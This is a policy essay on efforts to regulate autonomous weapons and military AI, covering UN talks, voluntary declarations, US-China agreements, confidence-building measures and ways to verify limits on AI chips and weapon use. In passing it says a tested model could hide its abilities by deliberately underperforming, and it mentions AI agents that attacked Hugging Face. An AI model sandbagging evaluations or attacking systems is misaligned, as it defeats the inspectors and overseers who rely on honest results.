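The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. This description was an achievement, since states had argued about it for a decade, though the experts later changed the wording. Under a description like this, a language model that ranks targets for an officer to approve is not an autonomous weapon, so most known military uses of general-purpose models would fall outside the rules.

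Several countries complained about what the group had removed to reach consensus. Brazil told the preparatory meeting that every earlier version, but not the final one, had called for reliable and predictable weapons whose actions people could trace. It said the experts had also weakened the prohibitions and left out an existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Panama regretted the lack of guidance on applying human judgement in practice. Austria blamed a few delegations that had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. According to RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the text and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

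The loss of the requirements for reliability and predictability matters because a rule on predictability would have given governments grounds to ask each other how thoroughly they had tested their weapons. The remaining requirement, for control and human judgement, is looser. Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise them "directly or indirectly", so the requirement may allow weapons that find their own targets, as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does.

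### The November conference

Before the review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding instrument to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. They wanted to finish within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine. Around 100 countries supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

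In talks that ran into the early hours of 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 (CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). The seven states had wanted the word "negotiate", but the conference's president said some delegations objected to it (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). A group of experts will draft the instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026)).

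This goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, because the experts must now write an instrument and not just its elements. But a state that opposes binding rules can still object during drafting and again when the parties meet to adopt the result. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty remained open. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude such a treaty by the end of 2026.

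Russia objects most openly to new law. In September its delegate told the preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions. He said autonomous weapons could help armies obey the laws of war, and that each state should decide how to keep such weapons under human control. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation deliberately dragged out the talks in November.

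The United States also opposes a binding treaty, but it worked for an agreed text. Before the experts' last session, it formally approached at least six countries to win support for its position on the draft, two diplomats told Le Poidevin of Reuters. Its delegate praised the result and asked for several more years, with smaller groups working on legal and technical questions. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected an American proposal to take five years, pointing out that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

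China's position is less clear. RBC-Ukraine lists it among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to, but in a short statement in September China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept. In 2018 it proposed a very narrow definition, under which an autonomous weapon is, among other things, impossible to switch off once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would have barely restricted China. Its support for a protocol would mean more if it accepted the broader description that the experts agreed on in September.

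Israel sided with the United States and Russia in November, as it had in 2021. *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (Anews, 2021) named all three among the countries with big arms industries that opposed limits on these weapons.

Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, according to RBC-Ukraine. France had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, but that is consistent with this preference, because states can also negotiate a non-binding declaration. India wanted to keep deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technology. Even if Russia had given way, the conference might still have failed to agree on a treaty.

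### What the Red Cross wants to prohibit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has made the most specific proposal. It would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed or used to target people directly. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposes restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature". Tanks and missile batteries are always military objectives, so recognising one with a sensor mostly settles whether it is a lawful target. A bridge or a lorry becomes a lawful target only because of how someone is using it, which a sensor usually cannot detect.

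The ban on autonomous weapons that target people would rule out using them to search for a few fighters in a large population, where false alarms are most likely to kill civilians. That risk is lower when the targets are tanks, because civilians do not own them. An army under attack by infantry would object that it could use autonomous weapons against the enemy's vehicles but not against the soldiers walking beside them. It could still fire on those soldiers with weapons that a person aims.

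Like the experts' description, the ICRC's proposal leaves out targeting software whose output an officer must approve.

### The REAIM summits and the Political Declaration

Voluntary declarations can cover more of what armies do with AI because no state can veto them. The Netherlands and South Korea began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023, where about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. Only about 35 states signed the text at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, and the United States and China did not sign.

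The blueprint covers military AI in general, including the decision-support systems that the weapons convention leaves out, and calls for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an expert commission that advises the summits went further in September 2025. It recommended that AI never be able to authorise a nuclear strike, that people remain responsible for military AI from design through to use, and that governments establish a permanent dialogue.

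The list of signatories may have shrunk because the wording became more specific, but the American government also changed between Seoul and A Coruña, and the summits alone can't separate the two explanations. CIGI points out that President Trump promised American dominance in autonomous weapons in his 2025 National Security Strategy, and that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster adoption of AI.

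The United States launched a voluntary scheme in The Hague in 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise to review the legality of their military AI and have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses. They should give each system a clearly defined purpose, test it throughout its life, train its users not to trust it too much, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The first version called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that sentence before other states endorsed the final text in November 2023.

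Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. It bans no weapons, and most of its commitments resemble rules the Pentagon already had, so it required little change from the United States. It could still have raised standards in smaller armies that had no such rules. It is unclear whether the Trump administration supports it. A government can stop following a political declaration without withdrawing from it, and other states may not know that it has stopped.

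### Votes in the General Assembly

A majority in the UN General Assembly can outvote a treaty's opponents. In 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025). The resolution asked the convention's parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiation". In October 2026, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a stronger resolution, which the ICRC described as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument.

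Only about 67 of the UN's 193 members are outside the weapons convention, so roughly 96 or more of the 163 states that voted for the resolution must be parties to it. This fits reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules in Geneva a month later. About three-quarters of the parties seem to favour a treaty, but the consensus rule lets the others block it.

The UN General Assembly can adopt a treaty text by majority vote and open it for signature, but it cannot force any state to negotiate or join a treaty. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. Russia never signed it, and the United States signed but never ratified it.

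The weapons convention may also contain a way around its own deadlock. Panama suggested in September that the parties look at Article 8, under which a majority of them can call a conference on a new protocol. Such a conference might not be able to adopt a protocol over the objections of the United States or Russia, since under the convention all the states present are supposed to take part in the decision.

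### Washington and Beijing

Rivals can also deal with each other directly, which lets them discuss dangers that they would not raise in front of 126 other governments. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. It required little of either country, since neither was known to want a machine that could launch nuclear weapons, but it gave each some assurance about the other's intentions. It did not mention the warning systems that inform such a decision, so a leader with ten minutes to act on a false alarm from an AI system would still count as being in control.

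The Trump administration first sought cooperation with China on AI accidents. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York and left the dispute over chip exports out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Trump and Xi agreed to an alert channel at the White House that week. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

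On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, it was still not public who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

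Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The reported agreement is much broader than the 2024 nuclear commitment, but the evidence for it is weaker. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of it in the written statements released after the talks. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", without mentioning armed forces.

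The understanding is also vague, since neither government has said what counts as involvement or which actions are major. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear rules on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also said China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies, which gives it a reason to keep human involvement brief.

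While Trump and Xi were meeting, American diplomats in Geneva were opposing a binding treaty. They told the other delegations that the two leaders had discussed human control. A government can favour human control and oppose a treaty without contradiction, since a treaty would let other states and courts interpret its promises. But a spoken promise between two leaders can lapse when either leaves office, and their armies may not treat it as an order.

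### Confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure is a modest step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other. It may be possible where a treaty is not, because rivals don't have to give up a weapon. They do have to reveal something, and some measures require them to reveal more than others.

Under a notification rule, a state tells its rivals before it tests an autonomous weapon or uses many of them in an exercise. If 300 uncrewed boats leave a port at night, a neighbour that has been told about an exercise is less likely to open fire. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, and the agreement has continued with Russia. A notice reveals the date, place and rough scale of a test, so the rival can send a ship to watch. Notification does not protect against lies, such as Russia's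 description of its troop build-up around Ukraine as exercises before it invaded in 2022.

**Incident hotlines.** Over a direct line, a government can explain that it did not order an attack and that a machine acted by mistake. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese military network instead, Beijing might well have suspected the US government. Officials may hesitate to call until they know more, because the explanation reveals that a system failed and perhaps how to make it fail again. A hotline also works only if the other side answers. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. And because people need time to talk, a hotline can keep a crisis from growing but can't stop two automated systems from exchanging fire within seconds.

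**Marking autonomous systems.** A light, a painted sign or a radio signal could show that a ship or aircraft has no crew and is steering itself. Without such a mark, a patrol may mistake an unanswered radio warning for defiance, or kill people by firing on a vessel it believes is empty. But marks may also tempt a rival to seize or shoot at uncrewed vehicles, because nobody would die. In December 2016 the Chinese navy picked up an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it five days later. Marks can also be unreliable, because an update can make a vehicle autonomous without changing how it looks. An army at war would remove them, so marking is mainly useful for peacetime patrols.

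**Geographic limits.** Two navies might agree to keep autonomous vessels 20 kilometres away from a disputed island, or two armies to keep autonomous drones out of a border strip, so that their machines have fewer chances to meet. Agreeing to a limit shows where each side most fears a clash, though the other side probably knew already. The limit may favour a side with plenty of crewed ships, which gives up less by keeping uncrewed ones away. Jamming can also push a drone over the line by accident, so the agreement would need a rule for accidental crossings.

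**Shared testing practice.** Armies can exchange methods for finding faults in weapons before fielding them. In September, the United States proposed voluntary exchanges as a confidence-building measure, and India proposed that states compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. Each side benefits from its rival's better testing if the faults could start a war between them. States are likely to share their methods, even though these show what an army worries about, but keep the results secret because they would expose weaknesses in its weapons.

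The United States and China have already agreed in principle to a hotline and to exchanges on testing, probably because these require the fewest concessions. Marking requirements and geographic limits would constrain forces at sea and along borders, where armed machines are most likely to encounter each other. But all five measures deal with accidents between rivals and offer civilians almost no protection from a targeting system's mistakes.

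### A treaty without the major powers, or a weak text with them

States have regulated anti-personnel landmines both within an existing convention and through a separate treaty. In 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons revised its protocol on mines by consensus. The revised protocol kept anti-personnel mines legal but required them to be detectable and, if laid outside marked and guarded areas, to destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan joined it. Canada and other governments thought it too weak and began separate talks in October 1996. In December 1997, states signed a complete ban in Ottawa. More than 160 countries have joined the ban, but the United States, Russia and China have not.

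The Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines, is the best precedent for going ahead without the major powers. Its members destroyed tens of millions of stored mines, and many countries that had once made or sold them stopped. Anews (2021) overstated this success when it described landmines and cluster munitions, which states banned in the same way, as practically outlawed worldwide. Russia has since laid mines across large parts of Ukraine, and the United States supplied Ukraine with some in 2024. Several European countries have left the treaty because of the threat from Russia (Al-Monitor, 2026), which suggests that a ban the strongest armies reject holds well until a member fears one of them.

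The 1996 landmine protocol is the precedent for a weak agreement that includes the major powers. It set a few specific requirements for armies outside the Ottawa ban, such as making some mines shut themselves off, which makes those mines much less likely to kill a farmer ten years later. But Russia also joined the protocol, and it has still laid mines carelessly in Ukraine. The protocol did not prevent the stronger Ottawa treaty, and may have encouraged it by disappointing so many governments.

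Opponents of a separate treaty on autonomous weapons argue that it would not cover the armies that matter. Singapore told the September meeting that a binding instrument would hardly be effective without the states most capable of developing and using these weapons, and South Korea warned that competing sets of rules would weaken all of them. In the example of the five states, suppose the state that accepts only limits of strength 1 owns 70% of the weapons, and the three that would accept limits of strength 6 own 20%. Multiplying the strength of the limits by the share of weapons they cover gives 1 for the text that everyone accepts and 1.2 for the stricter treaty. The numbers are invented, and the difference is too small to favor either option. The treaty would be clearly better if its example led the largest owner to hold back even a little, and clearly worse if it caused that state to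 leave all talks.

Such influence is less likely with autonomous weapons than with mines. The strongest armies could do without anti-personnel mines fairly easily, but they expect autonomy to become central to how they fight. It is also harder to shame a government for using autonomy, because autonomy is partly software, which journalists cannot photograph as they can a mine.

A separate treaty would still be useful in other ways. Most states will buy autonomous weapons rather than invent them, so a ban joined by 100 states would shrink the market and bind companies on their territory. It could also slow the spread of these weapons to people outside any army. After the conference, Mother Jones reported a warning from Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against such weapons, that individuals and criminal groups can buy or even build some of them. Members would have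 to make such purchases and production a crime at home, regardless of what the United States and Russia did.

A text that includes the major powers is worth having if it contains at least a few specific rules, as the mines protocol did. The ICRC's ban on targeting people would qualify, and so might a requirement to test weapons against an adversary who adapts. A general statement about human judgement would add little, because Russia and the United States already say they keep their weapons under human control. The September text leans towards such statements, and the experts have until 2028 to add more specific rules.

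States can combine these routes or switch between them later. Switzerland has suggested combining binding and non-binding parts, so that the major powers might accept a few firm prohibitions along with non-binding guidance on the rest. The states that want a treaty could also use the next two years to prepare their own. Governments that believe a treaty will go ahead without them may prefer to keep negotiating so they can shape it. If the talks fail in 2028, the treaty's supporters could take the experts' draft to the General Assembly, as happened with the Arms Trade Treaty, but by then more armies will have bought the weapons it would restrict.

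## How limits on military AI could be verified

Suppose an inspector visits an air base to check a ban on autonomous weapons and finds two drones with the same airframe, camera and computer. One fires only when an operator tells it to, while the other can pick its own targets. The difference is in the software. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, points out that armed forces would consider an inspection of that software far too intrusive. Even if they allowed one, they could load a different version as soon as the inspector left.

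A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be much easier to verify than a ban on autonomy alone, because inspectors can see guns, bomb bays and underwing mounting points. But around 40 countries already had armed drones in 2024, by Altmann's count, and they are unlikely to give them up. If a treaty allows remote control but forbids autonomy, an army can keep an autonomous mode ready in a permitted weapon. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that activating it could be as simple as "throwing a (software) switch". They expected the preparations to be harder to hide, since an army would have to test such weapons on a large scale before relying on them. That is probably true of a swarm built to attack warships, but a company can test a small drone out of sight in a warehouse.

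Software also makes it harder for governments to judge how strong their rivals are, as the think tank CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) warned. The report said AI could also make this easier by helping intelligence agencies see more.

### Reassuring a rival without helping it attack

An agreement to limit weapons has to reveal enough for each side to notice cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a large military advantage. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, no agreement will last, even if both sides would benefit from one.

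In their model, one state might secretly build a weapon while another watches. The first state keeps the agreement when

[λ + (1 − λ)τ] × S ≥ λG − k,

leaving out a small discount for delay. Here λ is the chance that a round of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other side notices work that has not yet succeeded. S is the most that the other side can offer for keeping the agreement, G is the gain from having the weapon and k is the cost of the work. The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

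Suppose λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1. The expected gain from cheating is 4 and the expected loss is 1 + 9τ, so the agreement holds only if τ, the chance of detecting a violation, is at least one-third. If spies and satellites would detect a violation only 10% of the time, the two states need inspectors. But suppose the agreement is worth 60 to the inspecting state and an attack is worth 55. If its inspectors learn enough about the other state's defences to raise the value of an attack to 65, it does better by attacking, so a state that foresees this will keep the inspectors out.

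In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors, and American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors to protect himself. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where he lived. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people who were planning a coup.

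Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They could not agree on limits for aircraft or armies. Factories could switch from airliners to bombers, so a limit would have needed inspectors. Britain refused to admit any because they would have discovered how few weapons it had, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

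The United States and the Soviet Union partly resolved the trade-off between verification and secrecy in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in American factories on those terms. The final treaty gave inspectors narrower access. A sensor at a missile factory showed whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type, without revealing the technical details of the legal ones. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a neutron detector, also used under the treaty, that distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the legal SS-25, which looked identical from outside. They note that AI has no comparable physical measurement. Researchers can partly interpret a model's inner workings,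 but not well enough to settle a dispute between governments.

The trade-off is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 kinds of military technology, including how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use and how widely armies and the economy use each one. Inspectors need closer access when the two uses look alike, and that access exposes many other secrets if the technology is widely used.

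| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: states agreed limits and could rely mainly on satellites | Warships and aircraft: states agreed limits with little or restricted inspection |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Production of nuclear fuel: states accepted intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology: states agreed almost no limits that anyone can verify |

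An inspector who learned how a drone recognises a tank would also learn how to disguise one, and might find a way to hack the drone. The lack of a drone treaty does not prove that inspection was the obstacle, because Vaynman and Volpe's comparison leaves out politics. Armies also value drones too much to limit them readily.

A technology can move between these categories. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, largely because Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American analysts could tell them apart without inspectors.

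Katzke and Futerman expect a project to build superintelligence would be easier to verify than most, because it would look different from civilian AI and have few links to the rest of the economy. This might be true of a government project in its own data centre, but it is doubtful for the companies now closest to building such a system, because they use the same kinds of chips to train models and to serve ordinary customers.

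### Counting chips and checking what they do

A treaty could limit the most powerful AI models or how armies use their weapons, and inspectors would need very different evidence to check compliance in each case. Training one of the largest models takes months on thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could look for.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides verification into two questions: whether a state's declared computers did what it says they did, and whether it has undeclared computers large enough to matter. The paper proposes six layers of evidence: security features inside AI chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers are largely independent, so a state that cheated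 would have to defeat all of them.

Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if states let them in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). They would visit data centres, compare the chips there with the state's declaration and install cameras to check that none are removed. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could also track new ones from the factory.

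The count of AI chips has to be accurate. Suppose a country hides 1% of its million chips, and each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for Nvidia's H100. The 10,000 hidden chips could carry out 10^25 operations in about 29 days, enough to train a very capable model. They would not all need to be in one building, because developers are getting better at spreading training across several sites.

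Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This reveals less than a visit does, but each chip needs a secret key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

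Inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. A data centre could keep a log of its work, and inspectors could verify parts of it. To check an entry about training, they would take a saved copy of the partly trained model, repeat the next stretch of training with the declared code and data, and see whether the result matched the next saved copy. They would then add up the chip-hours used by the verified work and check whether the remaining chip-hours were enough for a violation.

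Even a small share of unaccounted chip time can matter. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors cannot account for 4% of them, the operator could have used that time for about 4 × 10^23 operations, or more than 10^24 over three months.

Repeating the work also requires a computer that both sides trust. The inspected state has to believe the computer will not leak its model, and the inspectors have to believe nobody has rigged it. Security features inside the chips could make some of the copying unnecessary, but China would have to trust features designed by an American company, or the United States would have to trust features designed by a Chinese one.

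Some verification methods would work with existing chips. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly within the group but send out only enough to answer users in text, which is too little to take part in a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. They also estimate that in less than two years engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work, and could then fit it to chips already in use.

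They think most of the other technical methods need years of research. Baker and colleagues similarly concluded in 2025 that a determined state could probably get around the devices on and near chips until engineers had made substantial progress. Many of the devices did not exist yet, so their costs were uncertain.

Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. If each of 300 people on a secret project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it would be 95%. With 20 people, it would be only 18%. In practice, these chances are correlated, since everyone on the project may fear the same secret police. Iraq kept most of its biological weapons programme hidden for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

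Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as they can under nuclear agreements. Without some rule like this, a state could hide a violation by refusing access. But Iraq refused access when it had no weapons to hide, so a government that treated every refusal as proof could start a war by mistake. An agreement could reduce this danger by providing another way to check the same thing, such as a sensor at a facility's gate.

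Inspectors may also want to test a model's abilities. A secure area of a chip could run tests that both sides had approved, without showing either side the other's secrets. It could also confirm that the tested model was the one in use. The tests could still miss some abilities, and a model could hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly.

Monitoring chips reveals little about what a military does with a model. Scher and Thiergart think that monitoring every running copy would be difficult, and that the best approach may be to stop the model from leaving a closely watched data centre. But a military would want copies on ships and at forward bases, where the connection to a data centre might fail. Monitoring chips is therefore better suited to limits on building or releasing the most powerful models than to limits on using models for targeting.

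### Models too small for a limit on computing

A limit on computing would miss much of the software that guides weapons. Consider a program that finds vehicles in camera images and needs 10^10 operations to process one image. Suppose its developers train it on a million images and go through the set 100 times, making 10^8 image passes. Training takes about three times as many operations as processing alone, because the computer also has to work out how to correct the program's mistakes. The total is

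10^10 × 10^8 × 3 = 3 × 10^18 operations.

This is some three million times below 10^25, the level at which Anthropic proposed applying the strictest rules to large developers.

Much lower thresholds would miss the vehicle detector too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. It also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed earlier, they would train the vehicle detector in eight minutes, but would take about 18 days to reach the lower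 threshold and five years to reach the upper one.

Scher and colleagues designed these limits to stop superintelligence, not to cover small models used in weapons. A government could not close that gap by lowering the threshold to 10^18 operations, because a single gaming computer could train the detector in a day or two, and the rule would also cover models used in university coursework, farm machinery and security cameras.

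### Sealed records of each attack

Since inspectors can't rule out a hidden autonomous mode, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking each attack afterwards. When an operator ordered an attack, the control station would save the images the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The army would keep this record.

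A program would then turn the record into a hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash. A sealed device with a published design, which Gubrud and Altmann call a "glass box", would store the hash and the time of the command. Another glass box on the weapon would log the shot and receive the hash from the control station. If the weapon fired before the command or had no matching hash, the army would need to explain why.

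An international organisation would collect the codes during inspections or over a secure connection. Months later, when the details would no longer help the enemy, it could ask for the full record of an attack, recompute the hash and compare it with the stored one. A spy who stole the organisation's database would get only meaningless strings. Much like the sensor at the missile factory, the scheme eases the transparency–security trade-off by letting outsiders check one thing while revealing little else.

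A matching hash proves that nobody altered the record after sealing it, but not that the record was true. An army could film an operator pressing a button after the machine had chosen the target, or feed false images to the camera. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They suggest physical keys that the weapon would need in order to work, but an officer can leave a key in the lock.

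Under Altmann's proposal, a weapon that destroys itself in the attack would first send back its data, but a jammed drone may be unable to do so. In a war like the one in Ukraine, even an honest army could have many incomplete records, which could let a dishonest one blame jamming for records it had deleted.

The records might show how long a person spent on each decision, as well as whether they pressed a button. If one officer approved 30 targets in five minutes, the video would show that each decision took about ten seconds. Gubrud and Altmann want a stricter rule, under which the commander must be able to tell fighters from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. Inspectors could use the recorded images to judge whether the commander could have done so. But armies already use AI to sort through far more video than people can watch, and few would accept this rule.

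Altmann expects the extra equipment to cost very little compared with the weapons, because armies already record remote attacks and hashing software is widely used. This is a judgement about the parts, not a measured cost. In 2024 he still wanted simulations, hardware trials, rules for weapons that destroy themselves and a systematic study of how states might cheat.

### What a sample of records can reveal

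The organisation would not have to read every record. Suppose 2% of an army's attacks lacked human authorisation. Each record chosen at random has a 98% chance of being in order, so the chance that 100 records include at least one violation is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

With 149 records the chance rises to 95%. The total number of attacks hardly matters, provided it is much larger than the sample. Rare violations are harder to find. If only 0.2% of attacks lacked authorisation, 100 records would reveal one just 18% of the time, and inspectors would need about 1,500 records for a 95% chance. (The same arithmetic applies to an audit of surveillance searches.)

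These figures assume that the army has listed every attack, that the inspectors choose which records to see, and that every record is genuine and clear. If an army carried out 10,000 attacks, 200 of them unauthorised, and left 150 of the unauthorised ones off the list, the chance of finding a violation in 100 records would fall from 87% to about 40%. If it left out all 200, the chance would be zero. If it listed all 200 with forged authorisations, and inspectors recognised only half of the forgeries they saw, the chance would be about 63%.

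The glass box on each weapon would make omissions harder, because it would log every shot whether or not the control station reported one. It would not help inspectors find weapons that the army had never registered. For those, they would need other evidence, such as wreckage, witnesses or videos posted online. Altmann would also investigate attacks that looked too fast for a human, or swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control.

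A single unauthorised attack could result from a fault, so a treaty would need a rule for deciding when errors count as a policy. Inspectors might also have to wait up to a year after an attack for the records. With the payoffs from the earlier example of two companies, a promise that takes 12 months to check holds only if each side values next month's payoff at 94% or more of this month's.

Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, argue that records, routine inspections and national intelligence would together deter states from cheating for "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". This is plausible in peacetime, but an army that is losing a war may see clear benefits in cheating and may care little if inspectors report it the following year.

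### What inspectors have achieved with other weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997. By July 2023, its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes in all. They also inspect civilian chemical plants. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the chemical industry pressed for limits on these inspections to protect its trade secrets, as AI companies probably would.

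Undeclared chemical weapons were harder to verify. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons in 2017 and 2018. They relied on witnesses, munition fragments and samples, in which a laboratory can identify the chemicals that sarin breaks down into. Evidence gathered after an attack can therefore expose a violation even if the government denies it. The investigations did not stop the attacks, however, and in 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of one investigating body's mandate. Autonomous weapons would leave weaker evidence of a violation, because a bomb crater looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target.

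The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Violations are hard to detect because laboratories use the same equipment for vaccines and weapons, and some of the agents are microscopic. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded a huge secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from the site, but Russia did not admit it until 1992. A ban on autonomous software without any means of checking compliance could fail in the same way, because states might suspect violations but be unable to prove them.

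Conventional arms treaties succeeded by counting large objects. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Its members destroyed or converted more than 50,000 of them and inspected each other's bases. Altmann wants states to exchange photographs and dimensions of their armed uncrewed vehicles in a similar way. States could also limit the number of these vehicles, which would limit how many an army could secretly switch to autonomous mode. Counting would work for large aircraft and boats, but it would be much harder for small drones, which Ukraine alone makes by the million.

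Inspections also last only as long as governments want them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* describes the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces and observation flights as abandoned. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in the inspections and data exchanges under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty expired in February 2026, according to Fujimoto and Benz. The weapons it limited were much easier to count than software, so good measurements are not enough to preserve an agreement.

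In a newer book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can also make rivals more willing to limit their weapons. Rivals that used to rely on informal understandings choose light monitoring, while those that expect deception insist on intensive checks. If this is right, it would be useful to have tested verification methods ready, because the opportunity may be short.

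### Which limits inspectors could check

| Limit | Main evidence | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips in declared data centres | Counting, cameras | Possible now, with access |
| Number of large armed drones, or where an army keeps them | Base inspections, satellites | Possible now; poor for small drones |
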